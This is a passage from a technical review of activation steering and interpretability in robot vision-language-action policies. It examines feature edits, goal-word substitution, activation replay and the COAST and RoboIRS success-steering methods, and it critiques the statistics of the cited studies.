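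However, the features were rarely specific to one task. Zeroing an OpenVLA feature selected for one task reduced success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and by 17.3 points on a different one. The result for π0.5 was similar. Such features seem to support reaching or grasping in general, which makes them poor tools for choosing between two objects. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may miss a change of object if the hand's path stays the same.

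The researchers then tested the action expert of π0.5 on a physical Mobile ALOHA arm. They told the robot to approach either red or yellow chips and varied the layout so that it could not succeed by repeating one movement. At layer 17, the more they suppressed a selected feature, the further the hand stayed from the chips named in the instruction. The effects at earlier layers were noisier.

A robot that moves away from the red chips has not necessarily chosen the yellow ones, and Jin and colleagues leave reliable control over the target to future work. They also limited the range of edits on the physical arm because strong edits could cause large movements that might harm the robot or people nearby.

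On the same arm, they tried Häon and colleagues' value vectors with the neutral instruction "Approach the chips". They set six neurons associated with red or yellow to 10 and ran ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those of random neurons, and naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. By contrast, value vectors achieved 94% for the glass bowl. Both studies used versions of π0.5, so the success of a word-based direction seems to depend heavily on the robot, training data and task.

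Amplifying a feature also did not make the policy pursue a goal missing from its instruction. Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction and amplified a feature that had previously made it lift a bowl slightly higher, but the bowl rose no higher than it did without the edit. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, which shows how much the scene alone can determine what a LIBERO-trained policy does.

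Researchers can also combine many features into one direction. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses such a method as a baseline, based on 2025 work by Khan and colleagues. The method compares average feature activity between two classes of examples, discards features that are too rare or respond similarly in both classes, and converts the remaining differences into a single vector to add to the residual stream. Khan and colleagues built their classes from inputs that differed only in the target action, such as opening or closing the gripper, and tested the steering in simulation. Because this contrast is between two commands at one moment, steering with it could affect when a robot closes its gripper, but not which part of an object it grasps.

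### Changing the goal word inside the network

The best evidence that feature edits can select an object comes from changing how the network represents the instruction. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) gave a LIBERO-trained π0.5 one instruction and left its text unchanged. Each time the model ran, they replaced the sparse autoencoder features of the instruction's goal word with those of another word. In one scene, the instruction was to take the black bowl on the stove, and a second black bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. The edit replaced the features of "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet".

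The table shows how many of 20 simulated rollouts completed the other task after edits to the output of the first backbone layer. A rollout counted only if the robot finished the whole task, including placing the object.

| Original word → substituted word | 16 features per word | All eligible features, up to 64 per word | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove → cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Cabinet → stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
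| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → BBQ sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

In every scene, at least one version redirected 19 or 20 of the 20 rollouts. But editing more features sometimes helped and sometimes eliminated the effect, so an engineer would have to test each scene. In the cream cheese scene, editing random features also redirected up to 14 rollouts, which weakens the case that the selected features had a specific meaning there.

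Across the edits that Perales Valdes and Garg tabulate, 89% of the rollouts that failed the new task completed the original one. This is consistent with the policy tending to finish one of two available plans even when an edit disturbs it. But the figure includes edits that may have had almost no effect, and such edits would leave the original plan intact.

Steering also worked without the sparse autoencoder. Perales Valdes and Garg subtracted the average activation of the original word from that of the substitute and added the difference to the activation of the goal word. When doubled, this vector redirected 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts in the tested scenes, while random vectors of the same length redirected none. Single autoencoder features had little influence, since removing one at a time left success on the original task at 80% or more in 39 of 40 tests.

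The researchers chose scenes in which the policy used the instruction, because editing a word has little effect if the policy doesn't use it. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed 61 of 100 LIBERO-Spatial rollouts. In the selected scenes, changing the written instruction worked in 19 or 20 of 20 rollouts, so the edit offered no practical advantage over typing the other word. The edit matters mainly because someone could use it to change the robot's goal while the visible instruction stayed the same.

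Replacing just the goal word's activation worked up to layer 6 when the word described a location, but only up to layer 2 when it named an object. Replacing the activations of the whole instruction and the camera images worked up to layer 13. By the middle of the network, information about the goal has evidently spread beyond the goal word.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found usable edits at several of these stages in another model, MolmoAct2. It used both ordinary sparse autoencoders and features that each contain three directions. An offline test covered 52 new combinations of scene and instruction, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers checked whether the first proposed action chunk turned towards the object the instruction had not named.

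At layer 3, editing an average of two to four features of the noun reproduced 79% to 84% of the effect of replacing its whole activation. At layer 7, editing 16 to 36 features of the image tokens reproduced 85% to 97%. At layer 23, editing about one feature at the token from which the model reads out its action reproduced 84% to nearly 100%. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did better than the three-direction features on the image tokens and about as well elsewhere.

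If the first action chunk moves the hand toward the other end of the table, that is a good sign of which object the policy will approach. The first chunk is much less useful for predicting whether the policy will grasp a mug by the handle or the rim, since the two paths may hardly differ until the hand is a few centimetres away.

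## Does a steered robot aim at the object or at a recorded position?

A steered arm that turns towards the object's end of the table may have located the object in the image, or it may be heading for the place where that object always stood during training. The motion would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires moving the object.

### What happens when objects change places

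LIBERO makes it easy for a policy to learn positions instead of objects. According to *ManipScope* (2026), starting positions vary within squares only 5 cm wide in LIBERO-Object, and mostly 2 cm wide in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. The target is in one of two places across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, and all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout. A policy could therefore score well by associating the word "soup" with a position on the table.

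In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the scenes and instructions. In their illustrated examples, the arm followed nearly the same path after they moved the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, removed it or turned the instruction into nonsense. They do not report how often this happened, but the success rates are consistent with it. With moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 had the 0% success rates on this benchmark mentioned earlier. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that π0.5 achieved 20% on LIBERO-Spatial, 17% on LIBERO-Object, 38% on LIBERO-Goal and 8% on the long tasks.

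Most of these changes are fairly large, though researchers often describe them as slight. *RageVLA* (2026) explains that LIBERO-PRO has two position tests. One swaps objects between their starting places, and the other moves the target by 7 to 35 cm. The rates above come from the swaps. *RHO* (2026) reports that in the LIBERO-Object version, the target moves about 16 cm along one axis and a random other object takes its old place. An arm that goes to the old place will therefore pick up the wrong object. *ManipScope* points out that such a failure could mean the policy memorised a position or ignored the name in the instruction.

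The 38% on LIBERO-Goal also averages very different results. π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on three of the tasks and in none on at least five others. Grant and colleagues found a similar split without deliberately moving anything. On one long task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting states in one consecutive range but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the ranges on either side. A policy that was simply bad at the task would probably fail more evenly across starting states.

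Training on LIBERO does not make this failure inevitable. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a newer model trained on LIBERO succeeded 57.5% of the time after position swaps, against an average of 20.8% for π0.5. The newer model did worse than π0.5 when the objects kept their places but looked different (60.2% against 96.0%). The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reran π0.5 on the LIBERO-Object swaps and reports success in 149 of 500 rollouts (29.8%) instead of 17%.

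### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures inside the network. They ran a policy on one task, the source, and saved its activations at every step of a successful rollout. They then started a different task, the destination, in its own scene. At each step, they overwrote the live activations at the chosen layers with those from the same step of the source rollout.

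In π0.5, recorded activations replaced those in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action tokens, one for each command in the chunk. If the recording ended before the rollout did, the policy continued without replay. The reasoning was that a policy with a concept of the task, such as "pick up the cup", would apply it to the objects in the new scene, while one that had stored a path to a location would repeat that path.

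Their main measure, the override rate, compares the direction of each command with the commands from ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

Δ(t) = cos(command under replay, source command) − cos(command under replay, destination command)

The cosine is 1 if two commands point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their size. A positive Δ means the command is closer to the source task. If Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the step counts as a tie. The standard override rate is the share of non-tied steps with Δ above 0.05. The version with ties is the share of all steps with Δ above zero. The paper defines these rates over steps but usually describes them as shares of episodes.

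| Model | Override rate without ties | With ties | What the second figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | Commands |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | Commands |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | Velocity of the hand |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Velocity of the hand |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | Whole rollouts, no ties |

The π0.5 result covers 1,968 rollouts and hardly depends on how ties are treated, because they make up only 0.3% of its steps. For X-VLA, about 60% of commands are ties, so the share of commands closer to the source task is 99.8% if ties are excluded but 39.5% if they are included.

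Ties explain little of the drop for GR00T, because they account for only 5.6% of its steps. In the first test, which compared the model's commands, 57.0% of the results favoured the source task. In the second, which compared hand movements and covered fewer rollouts, only 6.7% did. Replay may therefore have changed GR00T's commands without making the hand follow the source path, but Grant and colleagues do not explain the gap. The share in the first test also varied by suite, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

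SmolVLA's 52.1% combines the rates for replay in the action expert (78.6%) and the vision-language backbone (25.6%). Replay in the expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while replay in the backbone tended to make it stall. The paper attributes SmolVLA's lower rate to the design of its expert, which alternates between layers that attend to the backbone and layers in which the action tokens attend to each other. The expert in π0.5 attends to the backbone at every layer.

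But the edits also differed. Replay replaced the whole residual stream after a layer in π0.5, and only what the feed-forward step added to the stream in SmolVLA. A weaker edit would lower the override rate even if the two designs were equally easy to redirect.

Even with π0.5, the arm followed the source path less closely than the 99.6% figure suggests. Grant and colleagues also compared the paths of the hand using dynamic time warping, which can match paths of the same shape when one is slower. By this measure, 87.0% of 338 rollouts were closer to the source path. The rate was 90.7% on LIBERO-Goal and 45.8% on the long tasks, where the researchers suspect that differences in path length distort the comparison. On LIBERO-Goal, the average distance from the source path was 0.105. If the unit is metres, as is usual in LIBERO, the hand was typically about 10 cm off, which is much too far for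 a grasp.

### Replay on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the unedited policy completed 160 of 210 rollouts. They then replayed activations between two of the tasks: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the instruction was about the toy, replaying the block task made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When the instruction was about the blocks, replaying the toy task made the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26. In the other eight, the arm also reached for the toy but failed to grasp the soft material and then did something else. The arm never performed the source task in 49 rollouts without replay, and did so once in 48 rollouts when the researchers overwrote the same layers with random vectors of equal length.

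The displaced-object test consisted of 50 rollouts, 25 in each direction, with the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In every rollout, the arm closed its gripper at the recorded position and released at the recorded place, whether or not it held anything. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. A displacement of about 1 cm was enough to make a grasp fail. After the recording ended, the policy performed fragments of its trained tasks, again at their usual positions.

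In another control, with the source instruction and no replay, the arm reached for the object in its new position. This result shows that the policy could use the camera image to find an object that had moved, although the paper gives no count for this condition.

### Is replay just playback?

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies have learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning stored movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But with replay, even a policy that located every object perfectly would move the robot to the recorded position. Replay overwrites layers 16 and 17, the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, and after layer 17 the network only has to convert the activations into motion. The current image can therefore affect the commands only through activations that replay has just replaced.

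An appendix to the paper confirms how close this is to playing back recorded commands. π0.5 turns random noise into a chunk of commands in ten shifts, and when replay fixes them all, the result is

commands = source commands + (new noise − source noise)

If the new rollout also uses the source noise, the last term is zero and the model outputs the source commands exactly. Grant and colleagues reused the noise on the UR10e because without it the arm followed the source task only weakly. The arm therefore repeated the recorded commands, which is enough to explain why its gripper closed on empty air in every rollout where the object was no longer at its recorded position.

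The simulated runs used new noise each time. In two examples, this produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in commands of length 1.03. Errors this large would help explain why the simulated hand strayed so far from the source path. The override rate can still stay high because random errors tend to cancel out over an episode.

The controls rule out some other explanations, but they do not show whether the robot is playing back recorded commands or aiming at a memorised position. Random vectors gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 simulated rollouts, which is close to chance. The content of the recording therefore matters, but it would matter under either explanation. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, and replay redirected all 54 rollouts each time. They infer that coordinate binding does not result from too few demonstrations, but playback would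 also work equally well with any amount of training data.

Shuffling the recorded steps is more revealing. The arm receives the source task's commands in the wrong order, so it might close its gripper before it reaches the object. The override rate still ranged from 70% to 87% across the tested checkpoints. A high rate can evidently reflect the general direction of motion, even if the arm could not have completed the source task.

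With partial replay, the current image still has some influence. Grant and colleagues mixed live and recorded activations at layers 16 and 17, where α is the recording's share of the mix. The table shows the results for 35 rollouts at each value of α.

| α | Commands closer to the source task | Destination task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 8.6% |
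| 0.75 | 100% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 11.4% |

At α = 0.25, replay ruined almost half of the rollouts but redirected only four of them. Simple mixing may be enough to explain the jump between 0.25 and 0.5, even though it looks like a switch between two stored tasks. The edit applies at two consecutive layers, so the live activation's share shrinks twice. If layer 17 changes the stream only a little, about (1 − α)² of the live activation remains, which is 56% at α = 0.25 and 25% at α = 0.5. The recording would then outweigh the live activation at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.25.

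It is also unclear whether the positions are absolute. In LIBERO, the commands are displacements, so playback brings the hand to the recorded place only if the hand starts from the recorded pose. If it started 5 cm further left, the same commands would leave it 5 cm further left at the end. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions could be relative to the scene, but they did not test this by shifting the whole scene. Starting the arm in a different pose would be another simple test.

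Replay is thus weak evidence about what an unedited policy aims at. The LIBERO-PRO results are better evidence, because those policies failed when objects moved even though nobody had edited their activations. On the UR10e, however, the unedited policy reached for the moved object. Both results could be true, because the two policies had different training data. Replay does show that a strong edit near the output can stop new camera images from correcting the robot's motion while the replay lasts.

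An edit at an early layer avoids this problem because later layers can still combine it with the image. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of the same length and added one direction at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Edits at layers 9 and 13 did not work in a pilot test.

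Similar edits worked in three of the four other models, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The experiment kept the objects in the same scene that the researchers had used to compute the direction. Repeating the experiment with a moved object would directly test whether a steered policy aims at the object.

### How much the instruction matters

A policy that relies on memorised positions still needs information to select one of them. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and found that its success depended on how well the scene identified the task. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows ten tasks, success fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. On LIBERO-Spatial, it fell less, from 91.0% to 55.0%. When instructed not to do a task, the policy did it anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

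They also gave the model an empty instruction and replaced the activations of its whole backbone with recorded ones. This raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 6% to 80%, and they take it as evidence that vision largely determines the action. However, they had made the recordings with the correct instruction, so the restored activations contained information about the words as well as the image.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Wulff and Cangelosi examined smaller changes to the wording in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instructions in five ways:

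- replacing a word with a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug"
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "drinking vessel"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming a random object that was not in the scene, such as a trombone
- deleting the whole instruction

For each change in wording, the original activation was restored at one layer of the action expert to measure how much closer the predicted motion came to the demonstration. If restoring a layer brings the motion much closer, that layer carries information from the altered words that affects the motion.

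Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but comparatively little to synonyms, general terms or absent objects. Reversed directions may have more effect because they can name a real alternative, such as the other of two plates. The weak reaction to absent objects fits the idea that the noun does not guide the search for the object. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found in rollouts that changing the object's name in a fixed scene made no statistically significant difference to where π0.5's hand ended up. But one of their three tests had only 60 rollouts, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

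The effects in GR00T N1.7 were concentrated in the early layers and rose and fell with its cross-attention layers, where information from the backbone enters. The effects in π0.5 were more spread out. Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects for every layer from gradients, which is much faster than restoring each activation, and then measured a selection of layers directly. The correlation between the estimates and the direct measurements was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 for π0.5, where the estimate for reversed directions also had the wrong sign. Their layer-by-layer map of π0.5 is therefore much less reliable.

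All of these measurements were offline. A larger error after replacing "left" with "right" shows that the word affected the proposed motion, but not that the arm would have gone right. Wulff and Cangelosi regard their results as compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, because a word can change the computation without changing whether the robot completes the task.

### Why a small average error can ruin a rollout

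Measurements inside a network can also make an edit look harmless when it is not. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each model's action tokens, then ran the policies on the reconstructed activations. One version rebuilt each token separately. The other rebuilt the average of all action tokens in a chunk, and the researchers copied that one vector to every position. The table gives average task success on LIBERO.

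| Model | Original activations | Each token rebuilt separately | Average written to every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

For π0.5, averaging the tokens in each chunk reduced success from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder retained over 95% of the variance. Variance measures how much the activations differ from one another, regardless of how those differences affect the robot's actions. Suppose that 96% of the variance comes from differences between scenes and 4% from differences between the 50 tokens of a chunk. Averaging could remove all the differences between tokens while preserving those between scenes. If the policy needs the token differences to determine when to slow down and close the gripper, the grasp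 fails.

Suppose that in a chunk of 50 commands, the first 30 each move the hand 10 mm forward with the gripper open, and the last 20 keep it still with the gripper closed. If averaging the activations also averaged the commands, each command would move the hand 6 mm with the gripper 40% closed. The hand would still travel 300 mm over the chunk, but the gripper would arrive partly closed and never grip the object. The same fault would return in every later chunk, so new images would give the policy little chance to correct it.

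The 95% score may also leave out the information lost in averaging. The averaging autoencoder learned to rebuild the average vector, and Grant and colleagues do not make clear whether the score compares its output with that average or with the 50 separate activations. A comparison with the average would not measure the loss.

Even when the autoencoder rebuilds each token separately, losing fine detail can reduce task success. At layer 11 of π0.5, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 26.7% when the autoencoder used 32 active features per token and 93.3% when it used 128. With a training method that makes the codes at neighbouring time steps more alike, reconstruction still looked accurate, but success on the long tasks was 46.7%, compared with 70.3% with ordinary token-by-token reconstruction. The researchers suggest that the policy lost information about which stage of the task it had reached.

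Averaging harmed the other models less, and X-VLA even performed better with it than with separate tokens. An engineer would therefore have to run the robot, at least in simulation, to find out whether a reconstruction is good enough for a particular model.

Much of the damage also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the network. In the table, it replaces the original activation, so anything the autoencoder failed to capture is lost. When Grant and colleagues kept the original activation and added the averaging autoencoder's edit to it, success at one tested setting rose from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 2.0% to 82.0% for GR00T N1.5. They did not run this test on π0.5.

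## Can steering make a robot succeed more often?

Three methods from 2026 steer towards task success, rather than towards a height, speed or object that someone has to choose. They record a policy's activations in successful and failed rollouts, then use the differences to edit activations in new rollouts. Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST) builds a filter from the two sets of recordings. RoboIRS trains a linear classifier on them, and SteerAct changes one sparse autoencoder feature when a rollout seems to be going wrong.

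### A filter made from past rollouts

COAST starts with 15 unsteered rollouts of one task. At one layer of the action expert, it averages the activations of the action tokens, which in π0.5 gives one vector of 1,024 numbers per refinement step. For successes and failures separately, it subtracts the average vector and computes the covariance matrix R, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction. The filter, called a conceptor, is

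C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and a is a setting called the aperture. In a direction where the activations have variance λ, the conceptor multiplies the activations' component by λ/(λ + a⁻²). With a = 1, this factor is 0.8 for a variance of 4, 0.5 for a variance of 1, and almost 0 for a variance near zero.

COAST then combines the success conceptor S and the failure conceptor F into "success and not failure":

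C = (S⁻¹ + (I − F)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

In a direction where S is 0.8 and F is 0.5, "not failure" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so C = 1/(1/0.8 + 1/0.5 − 1) = 0.44. During a rollout, COAST applies this filter through the gate introduced earlier, (1 − β)I + βC. With β = 0.3, the gate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.83, so a component of 10 shrinks to 8.3. If S were 0.5 and F were 0.8, C would be 0.17 and the component would shrink to 7.5.

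The gate never moves an activation towards the average activation for successes. The covariance leaves out each group's average, so if every success had the value 5 in some direction and every failure had −5, both variances would be zero and the two conceptors would be identical in that direction.

Most directions also have a C close to zero. At layer 11 of π0.5, C averaged 0.09 even at the largest aperture, so a gate with β = 0.1 shrinks most of the activation by nearly 10%. Later layers rescale their inputs, which probably cancels much of this shrinkage and leaves the retained directions relatively larger.

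COAST can use one gate throughout or a separate gate for each refinement step. A third version uses only the success conceptor.

### Gains in simulation and on a robot

The researchers fitted COAST separately to each task. The table shows average success without steering, then the percentage-point change with each method. Additive steering adds the difference between the average activations for success and failure, and SAE steering is the method of Khan and colleagues. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a vision-language backbone.

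| Model and benchmark | No steering | Fine-tuning | Additive | SAE | COAST, one gate | COAST, gate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | −3 | +4 | +17 | +33 | +37 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | −3 | +10 | +15 | +23 | +23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69% | −16 | +10 | +8 | +25 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71% | +5 | 0 | +8 | +11 | +8 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | −9 | +2 | +9 | +15 | +15 |
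| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | −9 | +3 | +10 | +16 | +12 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | not tested | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 |

In every row, a version of COAST has the largest gain, but its lead over SAE steering is sometimes only 3 or 4 points. Using failed rollouts doesn't always help. With π0.5, the version that uses only successful rollouts did about as well as the others on RoboCasa (56%) but clearly worse on LIBERO-Long (63%).

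The LIBERO and MetaWorld policies came from early in training, after 2,000 and 5,000 of 30,000 steps, because fully trained policies rarely fail on those benchmarks. An engineer could have improved those policies by training them for longer. RoboCasa is a more realistic test because it changes the kitchen, objects and lighting in every rollout, and its fully trained policies still fail often.

Fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it used only the policy's own successful attempts. The main text lists 15 attempts per task and the appendix lists 30, so a policy with a 40% success rate would have produced about 6 or 12 examples per task.

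On DROID hardware, COAST raised π0.5's average success by 40 percentage points across three tasks: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Each task had 15 trials, so the gain is about 18 more successes in 45 trials. For the microwave, a gate fitted to a single successful rollout reached 46% success.

### How much of the gain could be luck?

The paper reports using 15 rollouts per task for fitting and choosing the settings, and 30 new ones for measuring success. The published rates are hard to reconcile with this. With 30 rollouts, about half the rates should be odd multiples of 1/30, such as 27 successes in 30, but all 30 of COAST's task results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long are multiples of 1/15. Another table repeats COAST's rates for GR00T and describes them as the best results of a search with 15 rollouts per setting.

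The reported success rates are too high if they come from the same rollouts used to choose the settings. Suppose a policy succeeds 43% of the time and someone tries 12 settings that have no effect, with 15 rollouts each. The best setting will show about 64% success on average. COAST reached 76% to 80% from the same baseline, so luck could explain much of the gain but probably not all of it.

COAST raised π0.5's average success over 26 MetaWorld tasks from 58% to 80%. When the researchers kept the gate's pattern of shrinkage but applied it in random directions, average success fell from 58% to 55%. This is some evidence that COAST's improvement wasn't due only to luck.

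The results for individual tasks are less clear. In the ten tasks that the paper lists, the random gate raised average success from 36% to 61%, more than half of COAST's gain, so average success on the other 16 must have fallen from about 72% to 51%. A weak policy may sometimes benefit from any disturbance that stops it from repeating a mistake. The baseline runs on the ten tasks may also have been unlucky. The paper states that neither the random gate nor additive steering beat COAST on any task, but its table shows additive steering ahead on two.

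*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested COAST on larger samples of 200 new rollouts per task. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, COAST changed average success by between −0.6 and +3.0 points. On a physical robot, success fell from 28 to 19 of 90 trials, which could be due to chance. This test used the success-only version, so it does not rule out larger gains from the full method. But the results make the 20-point average gain in simulation look optimistic for policies that have finished training.

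### Does the policy already know the task?

The COAST paper attributes the gains to a bottleneck in the action expert. It argues that the expert's hidden states already contain what the robot needs to complete the task, but that the expert turns only part of this information into motion.

The strongest evidence comes from four MetaWorld tasks in which π0-FAST failed all 16 unsteered rollouts. The researchers used only "not failure" as the gate because there were no successes to learn from. With steering, the robot succeeded in 38% of rollouts on a dial-turning task and in 12%, 6% and 0% on the other three. The gate contained no example of the right movement, so the ability to produce it must have been in the trained weights. But the activations in a failing rollout may not have specified that movement, because the edit may only have changed the motion enough for the robot to reach a state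 in which the trained policy worked.

The researchers also show that the activations of steered rollouts shift towards those of earlier successes. But this shift could be a result of success rather than its cause, because success changes what the camera sees. Once a robot holds the mug, the next image shows a mug in the gripper, and the activations will probably resemble those of past successes even if the grasp succeeded by luck. The plots also use the directions that the gate retains most strongly, so the multiplication itself may produce some of the shift.

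Comparing activations before the scenes diverge would help to show whether the activations cause success or only reflect it. An experimenter could give the steered and unsteered policies the same first image and check whether the shift in the first chunk predicts which rollouts later succeed. In a stricter test, the experimenter would give the steered policy images from a failed rollout and check whether its activations still resemble those from successful rollouts.

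Some rollouts that failed despite steering kept part of the shift, while others returned completely to the path of earlier failures, even though the gate was still active. This suggests that the scene strongly influences the activations. If a robot misses the mug, the image of an empty gripper apparently affects them more than the gate does. But a gate that was too weak from the start would produce the same pattern.

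The paper reports that a gate from one task often helps with another, as it should if the conceptors captured something general about failure. It also reports that the gain tends to be larger when the two tasks have similar failure activations. The correlation is 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, so similarity accounts for only about 9% and 24% of the variation in gains. Similarity between success activations had no clear relationship with the gain.

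However, several of the transfer results are impossible as printed because they imply success rates above 100%. A gate from another task supposedly raised success at opening a drawer by 60 points from a baseline of 53%, and another reported gain is 80 points from a baseline of 60%. All the values would be possible if the table had swapped the source and target tasks, but the paper does not say so. The text also describes success activations as tightly clustered across tasks in one sentence and largely separate in the next. Until someone corrects these results, transfer between tasks is weak evidence for a shared representation of failure.

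### Pushing towards failure can also help

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered fully trained policies under unfamiliar conditions. For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts and trained linear classifiers on the action expert's activations. They labelled every moment of a successful rollout as success. They labelled a failed rollout as failure from the moment the hand left the region that successful rollouts had passed through.

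The edit is

r′ = r + sα(‖r‖/‖v‖)v

Here r is an activation, v is the classifier's weight vector, and the sign s is +1 or −1. The fraction scales the edit to the size of the activation, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as r. In each layer of π0.5, the method edits only the action token whose classifier best separates the outcomes, and only in the last of the ten refinement steps.

Lei and colleagues' method often improves success by steering towards failure, although steering away from it should be more useful. The method uses successes and failures to find v, which points towards failure, so s = +1 steers towards failure and s = −1 steers away from it. They tested one sign and switched to the other if success fell as the strength increased. They settled on +1 in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both physical ones. Success rose by an average of 29 points in those six simulated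 tasks, compared with 17 points in the nine that used −1.

Lei and colleagues suggest that v represents some quantity that a task may need more or less of. A more specific possibility is that v partly represents "the hand is too far to the left", since the labels depend on where the hand is. Adding v could then lead the policy to compensate by moving the hand to the right. This would also explain how a classifier can predict failure well without showing which way to steer.

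The simulated tests used 15 LIBERO-PRO tasks with a new background or swapped object positions. The researchers chose tasks that π0.5 completed roughly 10% to 85% of the time, so the results do not apply to tasks that the policy nearly always fails.

| Method | Mean success | Time per model run |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Choosing the best of 16 sampled chunks | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
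| Adding the average difference | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

This evidence is better than COAST's because it comes from 150 rollouts per task. With steering, the success rate rose in 12 tasks, stayed at 84.7% in one and fell slightly in two. Steering in a random direction gave a 44.0% success rate, about the same as no steering.

Additive steering did much better here than in the COAST experiments on LIBERO-Long, where it raised π0.5's success by only 4 points. Lei and colleagues added the average difference at the same carefully chosen tokens they used for their own vectors. With randomly chosen tokens, additive steering reached 56.5%, so the choice of tokens may matter as much as the method for finding the direction.

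Editing only the last of the ten refinement steps also worked better than editing all ten, with a success rate of 66.2% compared with 59.3%. Each step adds only a tenth of the expert's output to the block of commands, so editing the last one should have a fairly small direct effect. Yet it raised success on one task, putting a bowl on a plate, from 32.7% to 96.7%.

In another task, the soup and another object had swapped places, and the unsteered robot often took the butter instead. Steering raised success from 39.3% to 90.0%. The recorded rollouts came from the same swapped layout, so the steering direction could represent either the soup or its new location, and the result doesn't show that the policy learned to find the soup.

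Applying this direction to a soup task with a new background lowered success from about 59% to 46%. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the robot confusing the soup with salad dressing, rather than butter, in the new setting. A direction that meant "the other place" could also have caused the drop. By contrast, a direction for placing a bowl on a plate raised success from 62% to 86% in a swapped version of the same task. The direction fitted to the swapped version had not helped there. In both versions, the robot commonly failed by grasping the bowl inaccurately.

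Activations can also resemble those from successful runs without the robot succeeding more often. In the ketchup task that steering did not improve, some activations from failed runs with steering lay in a region where previously only activations from successful runs had appeared.

Lei and colleagues also tested Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, on eight tasks with 90 rollouts each. Average success rose from 35.4% to 55.4%, but the method needed several changes. They edited all 196 tokens that represent the action, and for each task they used whichever of two formulas for the steering direction worked better, one in five tasks and the other in three.

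Researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical robot with a clean background, then tested it with a different one. With steering, the robot removed a memory module from a motherboard in 22 of 50 trials, up from 12 without steering, and unplugged a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the steered robot still failed in 62 of the 100 trials.

### Waiting for signs of failure

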